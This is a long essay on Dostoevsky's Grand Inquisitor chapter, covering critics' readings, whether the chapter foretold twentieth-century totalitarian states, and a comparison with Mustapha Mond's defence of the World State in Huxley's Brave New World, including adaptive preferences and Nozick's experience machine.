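However, John's Gospel reports that after the five thousand had eaten, the crowd wanted to take Jesus by force and make him king, and he went off alone into the hills. When people found him the next day, he told them they had come because they had eaten their fill. He had fed them when they were hungry and refused the power they offered in return. The Inquisitor wants to distribute bread to gain that power, so Merezhkovsky has shown only that the two agree about feeding people.

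### What Rozanov and Leontiev concede

Vasily Rozanov, then a provincial schoolteacher, published the first long commentary on the chapter in 1891. He disagreed with the Inquisitor but considered the speech one of the most powerful attacks anyone had made on Christianity. He thought its strength lay in its picture of human nature, and he answered that reason is made for truth, feeling for goodness and the will for freedom. He saw lies, cruelty and servility as later distortions.

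Rozanov was right to look for the weak point in the Inquisitor's view of human nature, but he relies on it too much. A reader who doubts Rozanov's own cheerful view, as many would after Ivan's newspaper cuttings, might conclude that the Inquisitor has won, even though the Inquisitor's argument also depends on the guardians.

Konstantin Leontiev, a former diplomat who became a monk shortly before he died, conceded more, though he started from the opposite position. He thought Dostoevsky's Christianity was too rosy. He believed that faith begins with the fear of God and obedience to the Church, and that love comes afterwards. He told Rozanov in 1891 that Zosima's teaching was false and that Dostoevsky had made up his monks. He also said that real inquisitors had believed in God and Christ, probably more firmly than Dostoevsky did.

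Leontiev could accept a stern Church that does people's thinking for them, but he rejected this cardinal. Unlike the Inquisitor, he expected hell for some people and didn't believe that anyone could abolish suffering on earth. His remark about the inquisitors also supports a fair criticism of Dostoevsky, who made the cardinal an atheist and so avoided arguing with a persecutor who sincerely believes he is saving souls. But a believing inquisitor would still have to explain why God should want a faith that people profess because they are afraid of fire.

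### Did Dostoevsky secretly agree?

Lawrence says that Ivan is "of course, Dostoevsky himself", at least in his thinking, and reads Christ's kiss as agreement. Brown points out that Lawrence had reread only this chapter, so Ivan's breakdown and his horror at torture wouldn't have been fresh in Lawrence's mind. Readers of editions that print the chapter separately may see even less. According to Encyclopedia.com's page on the story, some of these editions leave out whole paragraphs that others include.

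The philosopher Lev Shestov made a deeper case in *Dostoevsky and Nietzsche* (1903). He thought that Dostoevsky lost his humane ideals during his four years in a Siberian prison camp, and that his rebels, such as Raskolnikov and Ivan, express his real convictions. On this view, Dostoevsky wrote Zosima's teachings because he thought the public needed to hear them. That would make Dostoevsky a kind of guardian himself, hiding a terrible truth from his readers and offering them comfort instead.

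Shestov's suspicion explains why many readers find Ivan more alive than Zosima. But novelists often write better villains than saints without being villains themselves. Shestov also leaves Dostoevsky no way to prove him wrong, because he takes Dostoevsky's praise of Christ as a cover for his real views and Ivan's attacks on Christ as an expression of them. Ivan reasons the same way about his secret league of unbelieving churchmen, whose members would naturally deny that it existed.

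Schmitt's version is more careful. He told Taubes that the problem itself had forced Dostoevsky to convey the truth against his own convictions. Writers sometimes make a stronger case than they can answer. But Schmitt is judging the quality of the argument, and the fact that Dostoevsky wrote it doesn't make the Inquisitor any more right.

Dostoevsky's politics are better evidence that he secretly agreed with the Inquisitor than the power of the speech is. He was a friend of Pobedonostsev, Russia's "Grand Inquisitor", and Schmid says Dostoevsky made Russia's salvation depend on preserving the authority of father, tsar and God. The 1954 essay in *Partisan Review* calls the Inquisitor "quite as Byzantine as he is Roman", and Merezhkovsky also thought the description fitted both the Orthodox and Catholic Churches. Dostoevsky seems to have overlooked much in Russia that resembled the Inquisitor's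 rule. Yet he wanted a tsar who shared his people's faith, and he told students in December 1879 that the Inquisitor's apparent love of mankind was really contempt.

According to the same *Partisan Review* essay, Ivan is the character with whom Dostoevsky most readily identified, but Dostoevsky was also obsessed with the person of Christ, even at Christianity's expense. Both could well be true. In 1854, just out of the prison camp, he wrote to Natalya Fonvizina that if somebody proved to him that Christ was outside the truth, he would rather stay with Christ than with the truth. He might therefore have found the Inquisitor's argument very hard to answer and still rejected it.

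### Do their politics count against them?

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and used his ideas to serve the new government. Merezhkovsky hated communism so much that he came to support Hitler. The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen thought that institutions exist to relieve weak human beings of the burden of deciding. He included Nazi phrases in his main book, *Man* (1940). According to Schmid, he approved of the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it kept out "uncontrolled liberal mass media".

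None of this refutes what they wrote about the Inquisitor. Merezhkovsky's later support for Hitler does not weaken the point he made about the loaves in 1901. It would also be wrong to read Schmitt's 1923 book as a plan for what he did ten years later. *From Roman Catholicism to Leviathan* traces marked changes between the 1920s and the mid-1930s in his attitudes to the Church, to humanity and to Jews. Church Life Journal's *Can Schmitt's Political Theology Be Redeemed?* says he was drifting away from the Church in the early 1920s, and that there is evidence both that he believed and that he was pretending. He may have been defending the Church while losing his faith in it, as the Inquisitor does.

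Other readers who agreed with the Inquisitor did not side with fascism. The Nazis dismissed Plessner from his university post in 1933 because his father came from a Jewish family, and he went into exile. Lawrence died before Hitler came to power, but he had already rejected the bullying of Mussolini's Fascists.

The careers of Schmitt, Gehlen and Merezhkovsky do bear on one of the Inquisitor's premises, that a few clear-sighted people can safely take over everyone else's freedom. All three were learned men who had thought for years about what makes authority legitimate, and all three supported Hitler. Lawrence, Schmitt and Merezhkovsky also never suggest that they are among the weak who need someone to take over their consciences. If people like them can't recognise a good guardian, the Inquisitor can't assume that his hundred thousand will choose good successors.

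Readers who think the Inquisitor was wrong have made the same kind of mistake. Jean-Paul Sartre, the French philosopher of freedom, thought Ivan invented the Inquisitor because he longed to escape his own responsibility. In 1954, after visiting Moscow, Sartre told a French newspaper that Soviet citizens had complete freedom to criticise.

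## Did the Inquisitor foretell the totalitarian states of the twentieth century?

Many readers have thought that the Inquisitor foretold the totalitarian states. In *The Legend of the Grand Inquisitor*, the American critic Philip Rahv (1954) wrote that totalitarianism had made Western readers notice how relevant the chapter was to modern history. Rahv, who came from Ukraine and had once been close to the Communist Party, thought that the Inquisitor had ruled Russia from Ivan the Terrible to Stalin, and that his power was by then "greater than ever". According to the New Statesman (2023), Camus looked to the chapter for the clue to the whole century. First Things' *Ivan Karamazov's Mistake* treats it as a commonplace that Ivan prophesied the all-powerful state.

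Totalitarian rulers try to control what people believe and how they live as well as how they vote, usually through one party and a secret police. Stalin's Soviet Union and Hitler's Germany are the usual examples. The Inquisitor predicts that the socialists will fail and that the Church will succeed in their place. People who call him a prophet often treat these two predictions as one.

### Rome and the socialists

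In 1879 Dostoevsky disliked both the Catholic Church and socialism, which most people considered enemies of each other. In the 1840s he had belonged to the Petrashevsky circle, a group in St Petersburg that read French socialists such as Charles Fourier. Rahv says Dostoevsky was trying to reconcile their creed with Christ. The tsar's police arrested him in 1849. After his years in Siberia he gradually gave up his radical views and decided that Catholics and socialists both wanted the "compulsory organization of human happiness".

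Dostoevsky linked Catholicism with socialism long before he wrote about the Inquisitor. In *The Idiot* (1868), Prince Myshkin rants that Catholicism is worse than atheism, and that socialism is an attempt to save humanity "not by Christ but by violence". According to Rahv, Dostoevsky also predicted in his journalism and notebooks that the Catholics would desert the kings and join the socialists.

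In Dostoyevsky's chapter, the Inquisitor expects the socialists to try first and fail. Their slogan, "Feed men, and then ask of them virtue!", follows from the teaching that "there is no crime, and therefore no sin; there is only hunger". Their new tower of Babel, like the first one, "will not be finished". People will then look for the priests, who will be hiding from persecution in the catacombs, and the priests will complete the tower, "for he finishes the building who feeds them".

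Dostoevsky drew some of this from memory rather than predicting it. Rahv hears Vissarion Belinsky in the lines about hunger. Belinsky was the critic who made Dostoevsky's name by praising his first novel, then tried to convert him to socialism and atheism. In an 1873 memoir, Dostoevsky wrote that even Belinsky knew that reason and science alone could produce only an "antheap", the kind of society the Inquisitor thinks people want.

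The prediction about Rome was wrong. Pope Pius XI condemned communism in 1937, and in 1949 the Vatican declared that Catholics who professed it were excommunicated. The Bolsheviks did persecute the Church, as the Inquisitor said socialists would, but mainly the Orthodox Church, which Dostoevsky hoped would save Russia from socialism.

### Shigalov's tenth

Dostoevsky had described a similar society in *Demons* (1871–72), a novel about a revolutionary cell in a provincial town. Shigalov, the cell's gloomy theorist, plans to divide humanity in two. In the passage that Rahv quotes, one tenth will have "absolute liberty and unbounded power" over the other nine tenths. They will become a herd, and after generations of submission they will recover something like the innocence of Eden, although "they'll have to work". Shigalov admits that he started from unlimited freedom and arrived at unlimited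 despotism, but insists that there is no other solution. When a listener suggests blowing up the nine tenths instead, Shigalov says that this might be the best answer but is hardly practicable, so they will have to make do with an earthly paradise.

Rahv calls the Inquisitor's society a later edition of Shigalov's herd, with a much smaller elite. The Inquisitor also adds a religion and a conscience to Shigalov's system. Shigalov explains his system to a room full of people and doesn't expect the ruling tenth to suffer, whereas the Inquisitor's guardians hide their plan and say it makes them miserable.

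The cell's leader, Pyotr Verkhovensky, admires Shigalov's system because everyone in it would spy on everyone else. He briefly imagines the Pope ruling at the top, by agreement with the revolutionaries. He plans to have his followers murder Shatov, a former member, so that their shared guilt will hold them together. Dostoevsky based the murder on a real case in 1869, when the revolutionary Sergei Nechaev and his followers killed a student named Ivanov.

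Verkhovensky is a better guide to Stalin's methods than the Inquisitor is. Stalin's police depended on informers, and in 1937 and 1938 he and his closest colleagues signed long lists of people to be shot, which made it hard for those colleagues to denounce him for the killings afterwards.

### Berdyaev, Rahv and Tulchinskii

Nikolai Berdyaev did more than anyone to spread the prophetic reading. He was a Russian philosopher, a Marxist in his youth, whom the Soviet government expelled in 1922. He thought atheistic socialism was an "inverse religion" that praised freedom while making people serve an earthly paradise (Slesinski, 2019, *N.A. Berdyaev*). Kharitonov explains in *The Image of the Grand inquisitor in State and in Revolution* that Berdyaev thought the Soviet state expressed the Inquisitor's spirit more fully than any other, because it oppressed people while claiming to liberate them.

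Berdyaev applied the comparison to church leaders as well as communists. After the Orthodox leadership in Moscow condemned the theologian Sergei Bulgakov in September 1935, Berdyaev replied with an article called *The Spirit of the Grand Inquisitor*. Bulgakov was in exile and in no danger of execution, but Berdyaev thought the Moscow leadership was acting like the Inquisitor by settling a question by authority so that believers need not think about it.

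Rahv says Russia's rulers have always used doctrine and deception to keep people meek, and that the communists merely renamed meekness "discipline". He therefore reads the chapter as an attack on every kind of power, including the tsars', whatever Dostoevsky intended.

Grigorii Tulchinskii, a philosopher in St Petersburg, makes the most detailed comparison in *Dostoevsky's Prophecy of Soviet and Post-Soviet Being* (2022). He points out that Stalin, who had trained for the priesthood, explained Marxism in questions and answers, like a catechism. The party put Lenin's embalmed body in a tomb on Moscow's main square. Tulchinskii also quotes the writer Andrei Sinyavsky, who called the Soviet state "a church without God" and said that Stalin's opponents, even imaginary ones, had to repent before being shot.

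Tulchinskii's best idea is that the promise of future happiness took the place of heaven. Soviet citizens did not have the happiness their rulers had promised, so the rulers told them it was coming and used it to justify violence in the meantime. He then applies the Inquisitor's model to Fabian socialism in the West, to China and to shoppers in consumer societies. That weakens his case, because a model that fits both Stalin's prisoners and shoppers can't have foretold much about either.

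### Bread and joy

The Inquisitor promises to take people's bread and hand it back, but Stalin's government often did not return what it took. In the famine of 1932–33, which killed at least five million people, officials went on seizing and exporting grain, and police stopped starving Ukrainian peasants from leaving to look for food. The hungry had given up their freedom, or had it taken from them, and still were not fed. Rationing in the towns does resemble the Inquisitor's scheme, since a worker who lost his job could also lose his bread card.

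After Stalin's death the Soviet government kept bread cheap and gave nearly everyone a job. This was closer to the Inquisitor's bargain, and people expected the government to keep its side. When it raised the price of meat and butter in 1962, workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk went on strike and marched to the party's headquarters, and soldiers shot and killed more than twenty people.

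Hitler's government fed most Germans until near the end of the war, largely by taking food from the countries it occupied. It also ran an organisation called Strength through Joy, which offered workers concerts, hikes and cheap cruises, much as the Inquisitor plans songs and dances for people's free time. But the Inquisitor also promises an end to war, while the Nazis wanted soldiers and taught boys to despise the quiet life he offers.

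The Soviet Union did not have the calm that the Inquisitor promises. Stalin announced in 1935 that life had become "more joyful", and within two years his police were arresting hundreds of thousands of people. Tulchinskii notes that the party promised in 1961 that the current generation would live under communism, and that its theorists later talked instead about stages of "developed socialism". The Inquisitor did anticipate the waiting. He says that people must suffer for a long time before universal happiness arrives, but he expects it to arrive.

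### One faith

The parallel is strongest where the Inquisitor talks about worship. He says people want something they can all worship together, and both states gave them leaders, flags, processions and enemies. The Soviet show trials come even closer to his idea of ruling through conscience. In 1938 Nikolai Bukharin, a leader of the revolution, confessed in a Moscow courtroom to plotting against the state he had helped to found. Fear for his young wife and baby son was a large part of the reason. The Inquisitor expects people to bring him their secrets because confessing is a relief, but Stalin's interrogators could not rely on that relief to produce confessions.

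Stalin also captured fewer consciences than his parades suggested. In the census of January 1937, after years of church closures and arrests, more than half of the people aged sixteen and over said they were religious believers, although it was dangerous to tell this to an official of an atheist state. The government suppressed the census and arrested some of the statisticians. In Germany, the great majority of people still belonged to a Christian church in 1939.

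The Inquisitor could say that these people only show how badly humans need something to worship. But they also show that ordinary people can keep a belief their rulers tell them to give up, which he thinks hardly anyone can do.

### A secret elite

The Inquisitor's guardians are atheists who teach people to hope for heaven, whereas Soviet leaders declared their atheism in schools and newspapers. They kept the famine, the camps and the special shops where officials bought food that other people could not get secret, but they do not seem to have hidden their beliefs. The historian Stephen Kotkin, who has spent years studying Stalin's papers, found that the leaders talked in private much as they did in public. Stalin apparently believed in Marxism, and no document shows him grieving over it.

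Shigalov's proposal that a tenth of humanity should rule the rest came closer to the size of the totalitarian parties than the Inquisitor's one guardian for every ten or twenty thousand people. By the 1980s about a tenth of Soviet adults belonged to the Communist Party, and the Nazi party had about eight million members at the end of the war, roughly a tenth of the population. But Shigalov's tenth would have unlimited power, while a factory worker with a party card had very little.

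The nearest real equivalent to the sorrowful guardian is Heinrich Himmler's description of the SS, which he headed. In October 1943 he told his senior officers in Posen that most of them knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that they had stayed decent and been made hard by it. He called the murder of the Jews a glorious page of their history that nobody would ever write. He portrayed them as a small group who did terrible things for other people's benefit, suffered for it and kept it secret. Rahv credits Camus with noticing that the Inquisitor's elite excuse their cruelty by saying how hard it will be for them to bear. Himmler made the same excuse. His officers' feelings were no evidence that they were right, and the people they murdered were not even supposed to benefit.

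Rahv also considers whether rulers need such excuses at all. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a party official named O'Brien tortures Winston Smith and asks him why the Party wants power. Winston gives the Inquisitor's answer, that most people prefer happiness to freedom and the Party rules for their good. O'Brien punishes him and says the Party wants power for its own sake. Rahv thinks O'Brien is right about what total power is, but that no real elite could live with that knowledge for long. Even the worst rulers, he says, have to believe they serve some noble end. The records from Moscow and Posen mostly support him. They suggest that the Inquisitor's speech describes what such rulers tell themselves much more accurately than it describes the lives of the people they rule.

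### Terror

The Inquisitor burns almost a hundred people in a day. Soviet records list 681,692 executions for political crimes in 1937 and 1938, an average of more than nine hundred a day.

The Inquisitor's subjects are also safe if they obey, and can feel protected, like chicks under a hen. Under Stalin, obedience gave little protection, and people could be shot for nothing. In 1937 the Soviet police sent each region a quota of people to shoot or imprison, and local officers asked for higher ones. Of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress, who had applauded Stalin for hours, the police later arrested 1,108.

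The Inquisitor expects rebellion to die away, whereas Stalin claimed that the class struggle would grow fiercer as the country approached socialism. Tulchinskii compares Stalin's claim with the state of emergency that Hitler's government declared in 1933, which lasted until 1945. He concludes that such regimes need a permanent emergency. If he is right, they can't become what the Inquisitor promises, because contented people wouldn't need permanent emergency rule.

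### Is the comparison just propaganda?

Marxists have good reason to suspect that critics use the Inquisitor to attack socialism. The slogan "Feed men, and then ask of them virtue!" is reasonable enough, since few people would lecture a mother on honesty for stealing milk for her baby. But a reader who meets it in the Inquisitor's speech may conclude that anyone who puts food first is halfway to tyranny. Dostoevsky slanted the argument by having the Inquisitor declare that bread and freedom can't go together, and by letting no socialist reply.

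The chapter works better as a warning against rulers who say that people must choose between eating and deciding for themselves than as a warning against socialism in general. Some of those rulers have been socialists, but the Swedish Social Democrats were not among them. They governed almost without a break from 1932 to 1976, gave Swedes pensions, health care and housing without asking for their consciences in return, and left office when they lost an election.

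The suspicion doesn't refute Berdyaev or Rahv, who both also applied the Inquisitor's speech to the tsars' Russia or its Church. Beauchamp, in *The Legend of the Grand Inquisitor*, accepts that the speech foreshadows totalitarian regimes but also places it in a tradition of utopian thinking that goes back to Plato. Dostoevsky understood an old argument for rule by the few very well, and twentieth-century dictators used parts of it.

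### Tocqueville's shepherd

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described something much closer to the Inquisitor's promise almost forty years before Dostoevsky. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he asked what kind of despotism democratic nations had to fear. He imagined a crowd of equal citizens, each absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures, under an "immense and tutelary power" that looks after their needs, manages their affairs and arranges their amusements. This power would be like a parent's if it prepared people for adult life, but it tries "to keep them in perpetual childhood". He wondered what was left for it to do except spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

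The Inquisitor also wants to keep adults as children, and like him, Tocqueville compares people to animals, a "flock of timid and industrious animals" with the government as shepherd. But whereas the Inquisitor burns heretics, Tocqueville's government covers society with small, complicated rules that seldom force people to act but constantly discourage them from acting. Suppose a woman wants to start a school in her village. Nobody arrests her, but after two years of forms and inspections she gives up, and the next woman doesn't try. Tocqueville thought the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit this kind of power because it was new.

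His citizens are also lonelier than the Inquisitor's. They don't worship together, and their rulers don't tell them what to live for. The Inquisitor would predict that they will soon follow someone who tells them. Germany in the early 1930s offers some support for this, although mass unemployment contributed more to Hitler's rise than too much comfort did.

Tocqueville's guardians have no secret either. The citizens elect them, and console themselves for being in tutelage "by the reflection that they have chosen their own guardians". He thought that voting every few years would do little for people who had lost the habit of running anything themselves, and he put more trust in local self-government, private associations, newspapers and courts. In 1958 Aldous Huxley similarly feared that future dictators would find pleasure more useful than force. Still, after more than forty years under something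 like Tocqueville's caring state, the Swedes voted out the party that had built it.

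## Is Mustapha Mond's case in Brave New World the same argument?

Huxley had already imagined a government that rules by pleasure in *Brave New World* (1932). In the year 632 After Ford, a calendar named for the car maker Henry Ford, ten Controllers run a World State of two billion people. Nobody has parents. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes, from the Alphas, who do the intellectual work, down to the Epsilons, who do the dullest. They starve low-caste embryos of oxygen to keep them stupid, and recordings teach children morals while they sleep. Adults have easy work, casual sex, films they can feel as well as see, and soma, a drug that cheers them up without a hangover.

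John, known as the Savage, grew up outside the World State's society, on a reservation in New Mexico where his mother had been stranded, and he learned most of what he knows about life from Shakespeare. Two Alphas who don't fit in, Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson, befriend him in London. After his mother dies there, John throws a hospital's soma ration out of the window and starts a riot, and the police take the three men to Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe. Mond defends the World State for two chapters, and John argues back, whereas Christ says nothing while the Inquisitor speaks.

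### What people give up for stability

Mond surprises John by quoting *The Tempest*. Shakespeare is illegal, but Mond says he can break the laws because he makes them. When John asks why people can't see *Othello*, Mond first says that it is old. His better reason is that people in the World State, who get what they want and never want what they can't get, couldn't understand a man who murders his wife out of jealousy. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the films they have instead, but says they must choose between happiness and "what people used to call high art".

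Mond says science must be restricted too, which shocks Helmholtz, who has heard since childhood that science is everything. Mond replies that what their society calls science is a cookery book whose recipes nobody may question. Real research might lead to discoveries that upset people's lives. The Controllers began to restrict it after a long war with anthrax bombs, when people would have accepted anything for a quiet life.

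Once Mond and John are alone, Mond reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who say that people turn to God as their youth and strength fail. In the World State people stay young and prosperous until they die, so Mond concludes that they have no losses for religion to make up for. But in the passage Mond reads, Newman also says that we belong to God because we did not make ourselves, and comfort might help people forget that claim without making it false.

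John says that God gives people a reason to be brave and to deny themselves things. Mond answers that a well-run society has no use for courage, and that soma gives anyone the patience that used to take years of moral training.

### Why Cyprus and Ireland prove little

Mond also claims to have evidence. When John asks why the Controllers don't make everybody a top-grade Alpha, Mond says that they don't want their throats cut. In the year 473 the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants and settled 22,000 Alphas there, with all the farm and factory equipment they needed, to run their own affairs. The Alphas neglected the land, went on strike and schemed to get out of the dull jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to govern them again. The Inquisitor predicts much the same course for mankind as a whole.

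Even within the novel, the Cyprus experiment is poor evidence. Its only source is Mond, who bans inconvenient research. The Controllers ran it once, with no comparison group. The settlers were also a "specially prepared" batch of Alphas, and Mond has just explained that an Alpha's conditioning would drive him mad if he had to do an Epsilon's work. The experiment therefore shows that people whom the state has conditioned to find dull work unbearable won't share it peacefully. People without that conditioning can share dull work, as students in a shared house usually do with the washing-up, even if they quarrel about it.

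Mond then undermines his own example by admitting that the state could synthesise all its food and has thousands of plans for labour-saving machines that it refuses to use. The jobs the Alphas of Cyprus fought to avoid were therefore largely unnecessary.

Mond explains the refusal to shorten working hours with a second experiment. More than a century and a half earlier, the Controllers put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day. The Irish gained three and a half hours of leisure, but the only results were unrest and a large increase in the use of soma. Mond concludes that giving workers more free time would be cruel.

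But the state conditions its lower castes to dislike books and flowers and teaches everyone to hate being alone, which leaves them little to do with a free afternoon except take soma. Workers without that conditioning have reacted differently. Between 2015 and 2019, about 2,500 public employees in Iceland went from a forty-hour week to thirty-five or thirty-six hours on the same pay. The research groups Alda and Autonomy reported in 2021 that they were less stressed and got as much done. The cut was much smaller than Ireland's, but the result suggests that shorter hours need not make workers unhappier.

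Mond makes the same mistake as the Inquisitor, who judges human nature by people his own courts have frightened into obedience. Both men train people to depend on them and then take that dependence as evidence of what people are naturally like.

### The two rulers compared

| | The Inquisitor | Mustapha Mond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | Miracle, mystery and authority, along with bread | Bottles, conditioning, sleep-teaching and soma |
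| Secret | There is no heaven | Old books, and new ideas that may be true |
| Sacrifice | His hope of being among the chosen few | His career as a physicist |
| Dissenters | He burns them | He sends them to islands |
| God | He preaches a God he doesn't believe in | He hides a God he thinks probably exists |

The two rulers hold nearly opposite beliefs about God. The Inquisitor comforts people with a faith he thinks is false, while Mond keeps religion from people even though he thinks God probably exists. If the Inquisitor is right that death is the end, his people lose nothing after they die. But if Mond is right about God, he may be depriving two billion people of the most important thing in their lives, and he has no idea how much they would be losing.

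Mond also doubts his own values. He forbids a biologist to publish a paper because it might lead clever readers to think that the purpose of life is a fuller consciousness or greater knowledge, which he thinks is "quite possibly true". A second essay in The New Atlantis, which compares the novel with Plato's *Republic*, quotes this passage to show the burden Mond carries. The passage also shows that he is reckless, because someone who suspects that happiness isn't the highest good shouldn't reorganise the whole world around it.

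As a young man Mond did forbidden research, and the authorities let him choose between an island, where he could have continued his physics, and a place on the Controllers' Council. He chose power, and describes serving other people's happiness instead of his own as a sacrifice. Caitrin Nicol observes in The New Atlantis that the Inquisitor gave up faith and Mond gave up truth, both to serve people they thought weak. Mond's sacrifice is easier to believe in because readers know exactly what he turned down, though he still has a butler, a private library and permission to think whatever he likes.

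Mond treats dissenters far better than the Inquisitor does. He says that exile is a reward, since the islands are full of the most interesting people in the world. Bernard begs not to go, but Helmholtz asks for a bad climate because he thinks storms will help him write, and settles on the Falkland Islands. Exile still keeps dissent from the public, as the Inquisitor's burnings do, because nobody in London will read what Helmholtz writes. Mond admits that without so many islands he would probably have to put dissenters in "the lethal chamber". He won't let John go with his friends, because he wants to continue the experiment of keeping him in civilisation. John tries to live alone in the countryside, but crowds come to stare at him, and he hangs himself.

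The Inquisitor needs a hundred thousand guardians to rule about as many people as ten Controllers rule in Brave New World. His people already have consciences, so somebody has to hear their confessions and answer their doubts one by one throughout their lives.

### People made not to want freedom

The Inquisitor has to persuade people who already ask what is right to stop asking, whereas Mond's technicians begin conditioning his subjects as embryos, so they never ask. In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) treated this difference as decisive. He wrote that miracle, mystery and authority "are not enough" to keep a dictatorship going indefinitely, and that the rulers in his novel had added science. He saw no good reason why anyone should ever overthrow a sufficiently scientific dictatorship.

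Mond therefore can't rely on the Inquisitor's most important premise, that most people are by nature too weak for freedom. He knows it is false, because the state could produce only Alphas, who can make choices and take responsibility within limits, but deliberately stunts most people instead. The Director of the London hatchery tells his students that all conditioning aims to make people like the work they can't escape. Suppose a doctor knowingly gave a pregnant woman a drug that would leave her baby cheerful but unable to learn to read. Few people would think the child's cheerfulness excused the doctor, especially if the doctor did it because the hospital needed cleaners.

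Mond could answer that his people consent to their lives more sincerely than anyone in history. The difficulty with this answer is what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which are wishes that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, that is a bad excuse for keeping them out of reach. Sen made a similar point about poverty, writing that a beggar without hope, or a wife whose husband dominates her, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so asking them how satisfied they are will hide how badly off they are.

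Consent normally matters because the person could have refused. If a surgeon drugged a patient so that she would agree to anything, her agreement to an operation would show only that the drug worked. The Epsilons' contentment is like her agreement. Asking them again wouldn't help, because the state has damaged the brains they would need to consider the alternative. Kant's test of openness, which the Inquisitor fails, is also harder to use against Mond. He could announce that the state puts happiness before truth, and most of his people would cheer, because they have heard this in their sleep since they were small.

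Bertrand Russell, who reviewed the novel, thought this objection was confused, because every child gets its tastes from causes it didn't choose, and parents and teachers try to mould its character. In a passage Nicol quotes, he wrote that it seems "we do not object to molding a human being, provided it is done badly".

Russell is right that nobody chooses their own upbringing, but he overlooks an advantage of parents' limited control over it. A girl raised as a strict Baptist also has schoolfriends, an uncle who drinks and a public library, and at twenty she may change her mind. The World State removes every influence except its own and makes many of its people incapable of changing their minds. It also chooses their characters to suit its factories, whereas most parents at least partly want what is good for the child.

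The idea of adaptive preferences is dangerous, though, because anyone can dismiss a wish he dislikes by saying that circumstances produced it. Mond does this when he says that people believe in God only because they were conditioned to. The Inquisitor could say that people want freedom only because Christ taught them to want it. Nor does the idea justify overruling contented people. A contented nun may have adapted to the convent, but that gives nobody the right to force her out. The idea works best as a reason to distrust rulers who point to the contentment they have produced.

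### Did Huxley have the Inquisitor in mind?

Rebecca West (1932) said in her *Daily Telegraph* review, *Aldous Huxley on Man's Appalling Future*, that Huxley had "rewritten in terms of our age" the chapter about the Inquisitor. She called the novel the most serious religious work for some years. She thought Huxley was attacking a modern spirit that keeps people so busy with material things that they stop wondering why they exist.

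West was right about the scene with Mond, but her comparison obscures a disagreement between the two rulers. The Inquisitor gives people a purpose because he thinks they would rather die than live without one, while Mond thinks he can make people who never miss it. Huxley partly sides with the Inquisitor, because even the World State holds services where people sing and take soma until they feel they have merged into one.

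West could judge only by the resemblance between the two arguments. Huxley opened the novel with a passage in French by Berdyaev, who saw the Inquisitor's spirit in the Soviet state. The passage says that utopias now look far easier to achieve than people used to think, and asks how to prevent them, but it mentions neither Dostoevsky nor the Inquisitor. Still, Huxley had discussed *Demons* in a 1929 essay on Baudelaire, so he knew Dostoevsky well.

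The clearest evidence came in 1958, when Huxley quoted the Inquisitor by name. American opinion polls had found that most teenagers had no faith in democracy and would be content to let experts rule them as long as they lived comfortably. Huxley compared them to the dodo, which lost the use of its wings because it could feed itself without flying. He repeated the Inquisitor's claim that nothing has ever been harder to bear than freedom, but added, "Nothing, except the absence of freedom". He thought people who give up their liberty when they are well fed will demand it back when the rations shrink. If so, their indifference comes from their circumstances, not their nature. Others had pointed out the parallel long before 1958, so the quotation doesn't prove that he had the Inquisitor in mind when he wrote the novel in 1931, but it shows that he accepted the comparison.

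The Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote his dystopia, *We*, about ten years before Huxley wrote his, and its ruler, the Benefactor, is much closer to the Inquisitor than Mond is. The narrator is an engineer who becomes involved in a rebellion. Near the end, the Benefactor tells him that people have always prayed for somebody to tell them what happiness is and then chain them to it, and that true love of mankind is cruel. The Benefactor's surgeons burn the imagination out of adults' brains with X-rays, and after his own operation the engineer calmly watches the torture of the woman he loved. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, finds some of Huxley's details "eerily close" to Zamyatin's, especially the duty to share sexual partners. Huxley denied having read *We*. According to Nicol, a mutual friend told Zamyatin the same, and Zamyatin concluded that such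 ideas were circulating at the time.

### Is contentment enough?

In his review of Brave New World, "We Don't Want to Be Happy", Russell sometimes managed to think of the World State as an improvement on the real world, but he never felt that it was. He suspected that people value happiness less than they suppose.

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this feeling into an argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind. If he is right, more matters than how a life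 feels from the inside.

Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that more than four in five students refused to plug in to Nozick's experience machine, but some gave reasons unrelated to Nozick's point, such as the risk that the machine would break down. When Weijers changed the description to remove most of these distractions, opinion split fairly evenly. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked students whether they would leave if they learned they were already in such a machine. About half of those told nothing in particular about their real lives chose to stay, as did most of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that fewer than a third of people would use the machine but about half would take a pill with a similar effect.

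These studies weaken Nozick's claim that almost everybody would refuse. Many people evidently prefer whatever life they think they have, which gives Mond's case some support, since his subjects would also refuse to leave. But the prisoners' answers show only that people will accept an illusion to escape something awful. The popularity of a choice also wouldn't show that it is right. And the people in these studies, unlike Mond's subjects, had all grown up free to form their own opinions about what makes a life good.

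Nozick's experience machine also fits the Inquisitor's world better than Mond's. A mother who dies expecting to meet her child in heaven is comforted by a false belief, much like someone in the machine. Mond's people really do play golf and go to parties, and they lose contact with reality mainly when they take soma. Nozick's other point, about the kind of person one becomes, does apply to them. An Epsilon who works a lift all day and wants nothing else isn't mistaken about his life, but his rulers have made sure that he will never be anything more.

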